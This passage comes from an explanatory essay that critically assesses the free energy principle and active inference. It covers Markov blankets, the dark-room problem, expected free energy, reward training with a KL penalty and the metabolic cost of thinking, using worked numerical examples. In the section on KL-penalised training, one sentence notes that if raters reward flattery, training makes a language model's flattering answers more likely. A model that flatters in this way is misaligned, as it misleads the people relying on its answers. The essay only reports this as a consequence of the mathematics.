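The values below zero are estimation noise. A band about as thick as the spot's radius separates the spot from everything beyond it, so we can't rule out that the spots have a blanket. But a thinner band also separates an empty patch of the field from everything beyond it. Pearson concludes that diffusion produces this separation everywhere and that it isn't evidence of inference.

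The study is a single-author preprint covering one model with one choice of settings, and Pearson used an AI system extensively for the code, analysis and drafting. The measures of inside and outside are coarse averages. Averaging can hide a dependence but can't create one, provided the choice of region doesn't depend on the values, so coarseness alone can't explain the positive result. Coarseness matters more for the blanket, because a fuller description of the edge might separate the two sides better than the net flows do. Pearson also tested the boundary only at single instants, so the result doesn't address the path version. Friston's derivation assumes noise, but the simulated chemistry has none.

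The spots also show that a free energy that behaves as expected proves little. Pearson calculated a variational free energy for them, treating the outside as the hidden cause and the flows as the observations. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, much as one might expect of an organism. But a simple measure of how far each spot's profile was from the average followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93). The reaction equations, which contain no beliefs, fully determine what the spots do.

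### Boundaries that move

Critics have often raised flames as a counterexample, because a flame moves along its fuel and no fixed set of particles forms its edge. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, answer that a blanket doesn't have to consist of the same matter over time. Their algorithm tracks many small elements and labels each one as object, boundary or environment. Labels can change, but an element can't go from object to environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm summarises each group with a few hidden variables, and doesn't allow the object's variables to interact directly with the environment's. It favours the simplest description that fits.

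Beck and Ramstead tried the new algorithm on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball knocks out the ball at the far end of a row. An older method with fixed blankets picked out the middle ball however the toy was moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on. On a burning fuse, it labelled the flame as the object and followed the flame until it went out.

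These are sensible divisions of a scene, and they answer the complaint that the framework can't describe flames, but they are weaker evidence that flames make inferences. The variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the flame's internal variable mostly tracked the release of heat. The algorithm also builds blanket structure into every description it tests, so it can't detect that a system lacks a blanket. When applied to the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point loops chaotically around two centres, it labelled the point "object" near one centre and "environment" near the other.

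Beck and Ramstead concede that steady-state blankets are rare, even in systems that have a blanket over paths, and that the definition of a blanket is too broad to pick out objects. To choose among a system's many blankets, they say, a modeller must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" and add a preference for simple descriptions. They don't claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. They also warn that the present version of the algorithm is unreliable for prediction, partly because it treats nonlinear effects as noise.

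The preference for simplicity changes what the principle is about. Beck and Ramstead observe that earlier work treated "things minimise surprise" as a tautology. In their version, calling something an object reduces the observer's surprise. We can check that claim, but it is about how useful a label is to an observer and doesn't show whether the labelled thing has beliefs.

### Evidence from neurons

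In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022), Takuya Isomura, Hideaki Shimazaki and Friston started from neural networks, without first looking for blankets. They studied networks that learn by Hebbian plasticity, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons it joins are active together, and a later signal can strengthen or weaken this effect. They proved that such networks plan and control behaviour in the same way as an agent that minimises variational free energy. In a simulation, one of these networks learned a route through a maze by trial and error. Isomura told RIKEN that any neural network "can be cast as an agent" obeying the principle.

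A single model neuron shows what "cast" means here. Suppose its output represents the probability that a cat made the rustle in the hedge. When there is a rustle, the output is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the strength of the neuron's connection. If w is 1.39, the output is 0.8, which was the correct probability for the original listener. If w is 2.77, the output is 0.94, which is wrong for that listener but correct under a model in which a cat is 16 times as likely to rustle as a bird. Every value of w gives the correct answer under some model. If the neuron also has a firing threshold, changing it is equivalent to changing how probable a cat was before the rustle.

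The theorem is an achievement because it covers learning and action as well as a single output, and researchers can use it to work out a generative model from a network. But a network that is bad at its task also counts as minimising free energy, under a model that is wrong about the task, so the theorem can't show that brains make good inferences.

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023) comes closer to a test. Isomura, Friston and colleagues electrically stimulated cultured networks of rat cortical neurons with patterns mixed from two hidden sources. The neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. The researchers used a generative model reconstructed from the recordings to predict how the networks' responses and connections would change, and they report that the predictions held. Drugs that raised or lowered the neurons'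 excitability disrupted the separation of the sources, which the researchers interpret as a change in prior beliefs.

The drug result mostly redescribes the drugs' effects as changes in prior belief. A drug that changes a neuron's excitability acts like a change in its threshold, and any threshold corresponds to some prior belief, so this interpretation would have been available whatever the drugs did to the neurons' responses.

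Predicting the course of learning is different, because the prediction can be wrong. Suppose that early recordings from a neuron, together with the learning rule, imply that its response to a rustle will rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but it stays at 0.6. The prediction would have failed, even though a theorist could still describe the neuron as making perfect inferences under a model in which a cat is 1.5 times as likely to rustle as a bird.

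The successful forecasts are therefore evidence for a particular account of how connections change in these cultures. They don't favour the free energy principle over an ordinary description of the same network, because the theorem makes the two mathematically equivalent, so both give the same forecast. To support the principle in particular, an experiment would need to test it against a rival learning rule that predicts something different.

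## Can free energy minimisation replace reward?

Some supporters of the free energy principle claim that avoiding surprise is enough to explain what an agent does, so the agent doesn't need a reward. The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. Almost nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so an agent that only avoided surprise should find one and stay there, which people and most other animals don't do.

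*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation about the objection between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as on what it senses. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of four outdoor scenes a probability of 0.2475. In the dark room the signal never varies, so its entropy is zero, but each moment of darkness has a surprisal of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Outside, where the four scenes are equally common, the entropy is higher, at 1.39 nats, but the average surprisal is lower, at 1.40 nats. The animal therefore lowers its surprisal by leaving. Friston adds that animals that evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark.

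Thornton thinks this reply makes the principle too easy to satisfy, because very different behaviours can all count as minimising surprise. He imagines three robots filming a football match, each minimising surprise with its own way of assigning probabilities. A patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture. One robot expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The third understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

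Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. But a designer who wanted good footage would reject the robot that likes blobs, however low its surprise was. Clark also doubts that free energy alone can determine which agent is best. Many species live in the same wood, and he can't see what would make one of them optimal.

Friston also claims that agents minimise their average free energy over time by minimising it at every moment. This can fail when acting now affects what is possible later, as it did for the traveller in the earlier grid who always took the lower-cost next step.

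He ends by describing the free energy principle as "nothing more than principle of least action, applied to information theory". He grants that researchers will have to work out the principle separately for each application. For an animal, that includes working out what the animal expects, which is the point in dispute.

### Are these expectations really desires?

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), direct the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein, who calls the problem serious in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018). Someone lying in a dark room will get hungry, but they can predict their growing hunger accurately, so minimising prediction error gives them no reason to get up and eat.

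The person would have a reason to leave if they also predicted "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone compare this answer with one from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone similarly argue that either people don't really have all these predictions about themselves, or "they predicted that they would" could explain every action.

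They also ask why a thirsty person should drink instead of changing the prediction, the same question as for the person in the overheated room. A prediction that nobody could revise would solve this, but people on a fast or a hunger strike do seem to revise their predictions about drinking or eating. Adding an exception for each such case would turn the prediction into a description of what people have already done.

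In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept that their theory has "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". They say predictions vary in precision, or how much confidence each one has. In the overheated room, the person expected 20 degrees and the skin signalled 26, with equal precision. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the signal, the person's best belief is 20.6 degrees, and opening a window can still lower the free energy by 16.2. If the expectation is only a ninth as precise as the signal, the best belief is 25.4 degrees, and opening a window can lower the free energy by only 1.8. A precise expectation therefore works like a goal, while an imprecise one works like an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that a hunger striker's political expectations have temporarily become more precise than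 bodily ones.

In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone reply that this brings desires back under another name. Van de Cruys and colleagues had described the helpful predictions as "optimistic", but whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what someone wants. An ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast with friends. Bodily needs can't account for everything people want. Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal, and they doubt that anyone would stay.

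Pessimistic predictions are a harder case for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions cause people to fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that action comes from precise predictions about the body's own movements. That would explain why someone who expects a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one. It explains the drinking example less well, because lifting a glass is a bodily movement that the person confidently expects to make.

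Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that their account is testable. They say that once a researcher specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else the organism does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is fair, but the initial expectations then play the same role as a reward function in reinforcement learning. A researcher who chose them after watching the organism could fit almost any behaviour.

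### Reward as a prior belief

Friston and Ao (2012) conclude in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* that minimising average surprise is enough to explain adaptive behaviour, without reward. On their account, an agent has prior beliefs about how one state leads to another and acts to reach the states it expects, so it doesn't have to learn which states are valuable. A policy is then a kind of belief, and a rewarding state is one the agent expects to be in.

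One of Friston and Ao's examples is the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back away to gain speed. In earlier work, researchers exposed an agent to an environment that forced it through the desired motion, and the agent later reproduced the motion on its own, even when disturbed. The agent needed no reward, but the researchers had chosen the motion. Friston and Ao then take on a harder version, in which the agent gets only "a function that labels states as attractive or costly", which is hard to distinguish from a reward.

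An exponential converts rewards into prior beliefs. If finding food is worth 2.2 points more than finding none, the corresponding belief makes food about nine times as likely as no food (e^2.2 ≈ 9), giving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Taking logarithms converts the belief back into rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant.

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) draws a practical distinction between reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the reward, and active inference, where the agent takes its own preferences into any environment. This is mostly a difference in how engineers organise their programs, because they can also give a reinforcement learner the same reward function in every environment.

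### Adding curiosity

Even if the right expectations keep agents out of dark rooms, they may not explain why agents explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats these as separate questions. Active inference answers the second by scoring each plan with its expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes in a form equivalent to

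G(π) = −E[ D(q(s|o, π)‖q(s|π)) ] − E[ ln p_C(o) ].

Here π is a plan, s are hidden states, o are future observations, and E is an average over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. The first term contains the expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs. The second uses p_C, the distribution of observations the agent prefers. The agent favours plans with a low G, so it seeks information as well as preferred outcomes.

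Suppose an agent can play one of two slot machines. It knows that machine A pays 70% of the time. Machine B either always pays or never pays, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. The agent's preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to a payment and 0.1 to no payment.

| Machine | Chance of payment | Expected information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
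| A | 70% | 0 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | 50% | 0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 |

The agent plays B, although A is more likely to pay, because one play of B reveals which kind of machine it is.

The agent also tries to match the preferred distribution, which can have odd results. If B had a 90% chance of being the kind that always pays, its G would be 0. A third machine known to pay every time would have a G of about 0.11. The agent would therefore choose B, giving up a certain payment for a 90% chance of one.

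In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Beren Millidge and colleagues found that this formula does not follow from variational free energy alone. They argue that minimising a natural extension of variational free energy into the future should still bring the agent's beliefs closer to the correct ones, and that the extension should still bound how improbable the future observations are. Their own version, the Free Energy of the Future, keeps the terms of variational free energy and averages them over the observations the agent expects.

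In the slot-machine example, if the agent will update its beliefs correctly, this version equals 0.76 for A and 1.20 for B, so the agent plays A. It differs from G by exactly the information gain, so the curiosity comes from an added term. B's G of 0.51 is lower than its expected surprisal of 1.20 under the preferred distribution. Therefore, unlike variational free energy, expected free energy is not an upper bound on surprisal.

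*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also distinguishes the literal expected value of variational free energy from the usual formula for expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* gives a different justification for expected free energy, based on paths of least action for the "precise particles" described in the earlier section on the free energy principle, and presents it as "a fairly universal objective function". This argument depends on the restrictions that define those particles, so it doesn't show that anything that minimises variational free energy must also be curious.

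This matters for the dark-room debate because *Curious Inferences* (2020), by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, used expected free energy to answer Sun and Firestone. It argues that an agent that wants to minimise surprise over the long term has to learn about the world, so it will leave the room even if this raises its prediction error for a while. The paper's claim that the terms for curiosity "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism" is too strong, given what Millidge had found. A better defence, which the paper also mentions, is that there are several versions of expected free energy and experiments could tell them apart, for example by offering an animal the choice between machines A and B.

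Sun and Firestone object that "long term" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They add that people reread poems they know well, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little time left to use anything learned. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

### When active inference maximises reward

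*Free Energy Principle* (Leventov and plex, 2022), an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning that also reproduces it under simplifying assumptions. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens in problems where the agent can't observe the state of the world directly. The standard active inference scheme can choose the actions that are optimal under Bellman's equation if it plans one step ahead, but not if it plans further. Sophisticated inference, a newer, recursive scheme, can do so when planning any finite number of steps ahead.

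The slot machines show why planning further ahead is harder. Suppose the agent has three plays and earns 1 point for each payment. The best sequence fixed in advance is to play A three times, which earns 2.1 points on average. But the agent could play B once, then stay with B if it pays and switch to A if it doesn't. This earns ½ × 3 + ½ × 1.4 = 2.2 points on average. To find this plan, the agent has to consider what it would do after each possible result, as a recursive scheme does.

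The example also shows the main difference between the two approaches. An agent that maximises reward explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward. With one play, it chooses A. With two plays it still chooses A, because trying B first earns 1.35 points on average and playing A twice earns 1.4. With three or more plays, it tries B first. The active inference agent chose B even for a single play, when it could not use what it learned.

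The stronger the active inference agent's preferences, the less expected reward it will give up for information. If we double the rewards behind the preferred distribution, the odds in favour of payment rise from 9:1 to 81:1. G is then 1.33 for A and 1.52 for B, so the agent switches to A. Doubling every reward would not change a reward maximiser's choice. As the preferences get stronger still, the agent comes to rank single plays by expected reward alone.

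Reinforcement learning can also include a bonus for gaining information. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) fits exploration objectives from both fields into one mathematical framework. Curiosity alone therefore doesn't show that free energy has replaced reward.

### Reward training with a KL penalty

In one common form of reward training, minimising free energy and maximising reward are exactly the same problem. A language model starts with a policy π₀, which gives a probability to each possible answer x. Engineers then train it to increase a reward r(x), but subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The new policy π should maximise

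E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over answers from π, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and that the first earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 1. If β is 0.5, exp(r/β) is 1 for the first answer and 7.39 for the second. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.739, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The best policy still gives the unrewarded answer slightly more often. If β is 0.1, exp(r/β) for the rewarded answer is about 22,000, and its probability rises to 0.9996.

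The proof is short. The formula for π* implies that r(x) equals β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence from π* is zero. Reversing the sign and dividing by β turns the right side into D(π‖π*) − ln Z. This has the same form as variational free energy, where π corresponds to the beliefs, π* to the correct beliefs and −ln Z to the surprisal.

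*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, 2022) applies this to language models, treating the starting model as the prior and the assumption that the model's answer is optimal as the evidence. In the example with β at 0.5, lowering both rewards by 1 leaves the best policy unchanged and gives likelihoods of e⁻², or 0.135, for the first answer and 1 for the second. Bayes' rule then turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.55 and 0.45, just as it turned even beliefs about the cat and the bird in the hedge into 0.8 and 0.2. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that the penalty follows from trying to approximate the updated distribution, although an engineer might have introduced it only to stop the model from changing too much.

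If engineers take the trained policy of 0.55 and 0.45 as a new starting point and train again with the same reward and β, the probability of the rewarded answer rises to 0.86. In Bayesian terms, they have counted the same evidence twice. If they drop the penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, whatever probability the starting model assigned to it. The objective then contains no prior, so training is no longer equivalent to Bayesian updating.

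*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty can produce more of the measured reward, but no more of the true reward that the measurement stands in for. Stopping early may therefore work about as well, but with more than two possible answers it won't necessarily produce the policy in the formula.

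*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the penalised objective. It proves the result for an agent's whole sequence of states, as part of a method for simulating reinforcement learning in "black-box" agents. Someone could also use the formula to imitate training without changing the model. If they drew 100 answers from the starting model in the example, about 10 would earn the reward. Counting each of those 7.39 times as much as each of the other 90 would give the rewarded answer 45% of the total weight, the same share it would have after training with β at 0.5.

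Blumenthal and colleagues describe a related method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which favours high rewards while keeping the policy somewhat random. In the simplest case, this is the same as starting from equal probabilities. If two answers each start with a probability of 0.5 and β is 0.5, the probability of the rewarded answer rises to 0.88.

They also explain how the penalty relates to paths. When noise acts on a moving system, the KL divergence between its steered and unsteered paths grows with the square of the steering. For the bead on a spring in the path version of the free energy principle, a steady push of 1 for one unit of time adds a divergence of 0.5 nats. The action for noise alone to hold the bead still at x = 1 for the same time was also 0.5. The KL penalty in reward training and the action in the path version are therefore closely related, which is probably the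 best mathematical support for the idea that all these principles have something in common.

But the reward is still in the formula. Bayes' rule determines how far the model should move once someone has chosen the reward and β. If raters reward flattery, the same rule makes flattering answers more likely. The identity doesn't settle whether a model trained this way goes on to pursue reward.

### Active inference agents on test tasks

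An active inference agent might learn faster or perform better than a reinforcement learner, even if it needs the same information about goals. In his thesis, Millidge tested this on three small control tasks, measuring every agent by the reward it collected, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Training episodes | Result for the active inference agent |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 2,000 | Slower at first than an actor-critic learner, but better in the end; both beat Q-learning |
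| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 20,000 | Consistently better than both |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 15,000 | Much worse than a simple policy-gradient learner, and similar to the other methods |

Millidge says the reasons for the Lunar Lander result are unclear. He built the active inference agents himself and compared them with basic versions of the other algorithms. The results show that active inference can work on such tasks, but five runs on three simple tasks are weak evidence that it is better in general.

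Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious case in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, suggesting that their approach may learn goal-directed behaviour more efficiently than methods such as Q-learning. Nine of the ten authors list an affiliation with VERSES, which develops active inference systems. They illustrate the approach with one small arcade game. The agent starts without a model of the game and builds one from its observations. It keeps sequences that lead from one rewarded state to another, excludes moves into punished states, and then works backward to find the fewest steps to a goal.

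They say that the agent's objective is to maximise the evidence for a model of rewarded behaviour rather than to maximise reward. But rewards and punishments still determine which parts of the model the agent keeps. They also argue that methods based on Bellman's equation are suboptimal by construction because they assign values to states rather than to beliefs about states. But Bellman's method can assign values to beliefs too, as in the calculation for three plays of the slot machines, which compared what the agent should do after learning that B was good or bad.

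Treating punishment as a ban makes sense in a game where a single mistake ends play. It works less well when penalties vary in size. If the traveller in the earlier grid treats C, which has a penalty of 6, as forbidden and takes the fewest steps to I, five four-move routes remain. Their total penalties range from 7 to 11, but this rule gives the traveller no way to choose between them.

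## Do brains and people minimise energy or effort?

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, as the physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 either way. This reduces the cell's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the machine must give off at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

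The human brain uses about 20% of the body's metabolic energy, although it makes up only 2% of the body's mass (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026, *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*). If an adult at rest uses 100 watts, the brain uses 20. About 80% of the brain's energy maintains its baseline state, for example by pumping ions back across the membranes of neurons. The remaining 20% powers electrical signalling that varies with what the brain is doing.

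Hard thinking adds surprisingly little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports their conclusion that the brain uses only 5% more energy on effortful, goal-directed tasks than at rest. For a brain that uses 20 watts, this is 1 extra watt. An hour of hard thinking would then use an extra 3,600 joules, or a little less than one kilocalorie, so someone who gives up on a crossword and rests saves almost no energy.

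Some measurements are higher. *Methylphenidate Decreased the Amount of Glucose Needed by the Brain* reports brain scans of 23 people, whose whole-brain glucose use rose by an average of 21% (standard deviation 26%) during a cognitive task. When people took methylphenidate (the stimulant sold as Ritalin) before the task, the average increase was 11%. Energy use may have risen by less than glucose use, because active brain tissue can break down some glucose without oxygen, which releases much less energy per molecule. Even a 21% rise in energy use would add only about 4 watts.

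Whole-brain totals can also hide larger changes in particular areas. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* argues that brain imaging could not work without substantial local increases in energy demand. It gives the example that intense visual stimulation lowers glucose levels in the visual cortex, although seeing doesn't feel effortful. This supports the case for local increases, but it also shows that we can't use the feeling of effort to measure the brain's energy use.

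### The cost of useless memory

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) provides the best physical link between energy and inference. It covers any system that responds to a changing signal, such as a cell receptor that responds to nearby food. The receptor's memory is the mutual information between its state at time t, s_t, and the current signal, x_t, so I_mem = I[s_t; x_t]. Its predictive power is the mutual information between its state and the next signal, I_pred = I[s_t; x_{t+1}].

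The signal changes first, doing work on the receptor while the receptor's state stays the same. Then the receptor adjusts and exchanges heat with its surroundings. The work is not all wasted, because some of it raises the receptor's free energy and could in principle be recovered. Away from equilibrium, the average free energy is

F = ⟨E⟩ − k_BT H[s|x],

where H[s|x] is the uncertainty that remains about the receptor's state once we know the signal. While the signal changes, the work equals the change in average energy ⟨E⟩. Subtracting the change in free energy from the work therefore cancels the energies and leaves only the uncertainties:

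W_wasted = k_BT (H[s_t|x_{t+1}] − H[s_t|x_t]) = k_BT (I_mem − I_pred).

So the energy wasted in this step is proportional to how much of the receptor's information about the present doesn't help predict what comes next. Still and colleagues call this unhelpful information "useless nostalgia".

Suppose food is present half the time, and the receptor's state matches the presence or absence of food 90% of the time. The receptor's memory is then 0.53 bits. If the presence or absence of food has an 80% chance of staying the same at the next moment, the receptor's current state matches it at that moment 74% of the time, which gives a predictive power of 0.17 bits. The other 0.36 bits are useless and waste about 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the presence or absence of food were random at every moment, all 0.53 bits would be useless and would waste about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

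A receptor that ignores food keeps no memory of it, so it wastes no energy on memory. It is like an agent that stays in a dark room to avoid surprise. Still and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to systems that keep some memory of their surroundings. Such a system has to predict well to reach maximum efficiency, but the theorem doesn't explain why it should have a memory at all.

The receptor also wastes energy when it adjusts to the new signal, so useless memory sets only a lower limit on the total waste. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple systems the total waste equals this limit when the signal changes very slowly. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the derivation of the limit assumes the receptor loses free energy as it adjusts. The limit need not hold for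 a receptor that uses fuel to push itself away from equilibrium.

Predicting well can require wasting more energy. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) studied receptors that follow an oscillating chemical signal. For small oscillations, they give off heat in proportion to μω/(μ² + ω²), where μ is how fast the receptor responds and ω is the frequency of the signal. The heat is greatest when μ equals ω, and the receptors also predict best when the two are roughly equal. A receptor that responded ten times faster would give off about a fifth as much heat but predict less well. This is compatible with the theorem of Still and colleagues, which sets a minimum waste for a given amount of useless memory but doesn't imply that the best predictor wastes the least energy.

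Brains use far more energy than these limits require if we count only the signals between neurons as computing. At Landauer's limit, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. That is about 80 billion bits per second for each of its roughly 86 billion neurons, whereas a neuron that fires ten times a second might send a few dozen. The gap is much smaller if every chemical step counts as computing. Still and colleagues put the energy released by one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, at about 500 millielectronvolts, enough to erase nearly 30 bits.

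The theorem therefore does little to explain why large brains predict. If a brain held a trillion bits of useless memory and dissipated the minimum energy for each bit a thousand times a second, it would waste about 3 millionths of a watt. Good prediction may save a brain far more energy in other ways, for example by preventing a wasted journey, but the theorem doesn't cover these savings. It also assumes that the system has no influence on the signal, whereas animals constantly change what they sense by moving.

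### Where organisms do save energy

Some parts of living things come close to physical limits. Still and colleagues mention F₁-ATPase, an enzyme with a rotating part, and myosin V, a protein that hauls cargo around the cell. Both can push nearly as hard as the energy from ATP allows.

Neurons also seem to economise on energy. According to the efficient coding hypothesis that Otto and colleagues describe, the brain tends to use lower firing rates than those that would convey the most information, because lower rates convey more information per molecule of ATP. Suppose a neuron either fires or stays silent in each short interval, and uses 1 unit of energy per interval plus 20 more if it fires. Firing half the time conveys up to 1 bit per interval for an average of 11 units, or 0.09 bits per unit. Firing a tenth of the time conveys up to 0.47 bits for 3 units, or 0.16 bits per unit. The neuron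 would use the least energy by never firing, but it would then convey nothing, so a code that maximises information per joule does not minimise energy use.

Otto and colleagues report that starving fruit flies stop forming long-term memories, which take a lot of energy, while their neurons represent food cues more precisely. They also cite experiments in which removing a limit on the energy supply to memory circuits improved long-term memory in flies and mice. So these brains ordinarily limit the energy they use, at the expense of memory.

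Walking provides the clearest evidence from human behaviour. In 2015, Jessica Selinger and colleagues fitted people with motorised knee braces that made their usual step rate use more energy and a faster or slower one use less. Within minutes the walkers moved to the new rate that used the least energy, even though it saved them less than 5%. The experiment is convincing because the researchers could measure the energy used at each step rate separately from people's preferences, so the result would have counted against energy minimisation if the walkers had kept their old rate.

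But the walkers minimised the energy they used on a task that the researchers had set. They would have used much less by standing still, just as the thrown ball would have had less energy if it had stayed on the ground. A more efficient gait also saves more energy than thinking less. If walking takes 250 watts, a 5% saving is about 12 watts, while resting the mind saves about 1 watt by Jamadar and colleagues' estimate. Selection for lower energy use would therefore have favoured an efficient gait more strongly than an idle mind, which may help explain why curiosity has survived.

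Jamadar and colleagues describe brain systems as maximising complex and adaptive behaviour while minimising energy use. They write that species balance the two differently, and that humans lean towards complex behaviour and relatively high energy use. On this description, energy is one side of a trade-off, and a species that minimised only energy would do better with a smaller brain.

### A least-action principle for neurons

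Senn, Dold and colleagues (2024), in *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits*, give the cortex an action of its own. They model pyramidal neurons, which receive sensory input on branches near the cell body and feedback from other brain areas on a more distant set of branches. Let u_i be the voltage of neuron i, r̄_j the smoothed firing rate of neuron j, and W_ij the strength of the connection from j to i. The sensory input alone would produce the voltage ΣW_ij r̄_j, and any difference from this prediction counts as an error. The Lagrangian is

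L = ½ Σ_i (u_i − Σ_j W_ij r̄_j)² + (β/2) Σ_o (u*_o − u_o)².

The second sum covers only the output neurons. It measures the difference between each neuron's voltage and a target, u*_o, and β sets how strongly the voltage is pulled toward that target.

Suppose the input to a single output neuron would alone produce a voltage u of 2, the target is 6, and β is 1. L is then ½(u − 2)² + ½(6 − u)², which is smallest at u = 4, where L is also 4. The neuron's connections then strengthen, raising the voltage that the input produces. Once the input alone produces 6, L is zero and learning stops. The formula has the same form as the free energy of the person in the overheated room, who compromised between 20 and 26 degrees.

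Signals take time to build up in a neuron, so a network that corrected only its present errors would always lag behind. In Senn and colleagues' model, each neuron therefore extrapolates by sending r = ρ + τρ̇, where ρ is the rate that its present voltage would produce, ρ̇ is how fast this rate is changing, and τ is the delay. If ρ is 20 impulses per second and rising by 1 per millisecond, and the delay is 10 milliseconds, the neuron fires at 30 impulses per second. This look-ahead cancels the delay in the next neuron, so L can be minimal at every moment, not only when summed over the whole path.

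Recordings from pyramidal neurons support part of this account by showing that the firing rate depends on both the voltage and how quickly it is rising. The larger claim, that neurons represent errors ahead of time and learn from them, still needs testing. The University of Bern's summary, *Searching the most efficient path to real-time learning*, presents the theory as a way to prompt such experiments.

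In this theory, neurons reduce prediction error, which is computed from voltages. This isn't the same as reducing metabolic energy, because a neuron can match its input perfectly while firing fast and using a lot of ATP. Senn and colleagues also don't specify the source of the target, which could be an instruction, an expected reward or another prediction inside the brain. If the target in the example were 0 instead of 6, the same principle would train the neuron to ignore its input. The theory proposes in detail how neurons might reduce errors, but its success would not show that brains or people avoid work.

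### Choosing the easier task

Psychologists had a principle of least effort long before these theories. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed the "law of less work", under which an animal gradually learns to choose whichever of two courses of action takes less work, if both have brought the same reward equally often. The law applies only when the rewards are equal, so it is a much weaker claim than that animals always do as little as possible.

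Wouter Kool and colleagues tested whether people avoid mental effort in 2010, using the demand selection task. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* describes the task. On each trial, a participant chooses between two patterns, and the choice reveals a digit. Depending on the digit's colour, the participant judges either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is above or below 5. The type of judgement changes on about 10% of trials with one pattern and about 90% with the other, which is more demanding. The researchers tell participants that they may choose freely and don't mention the difference.

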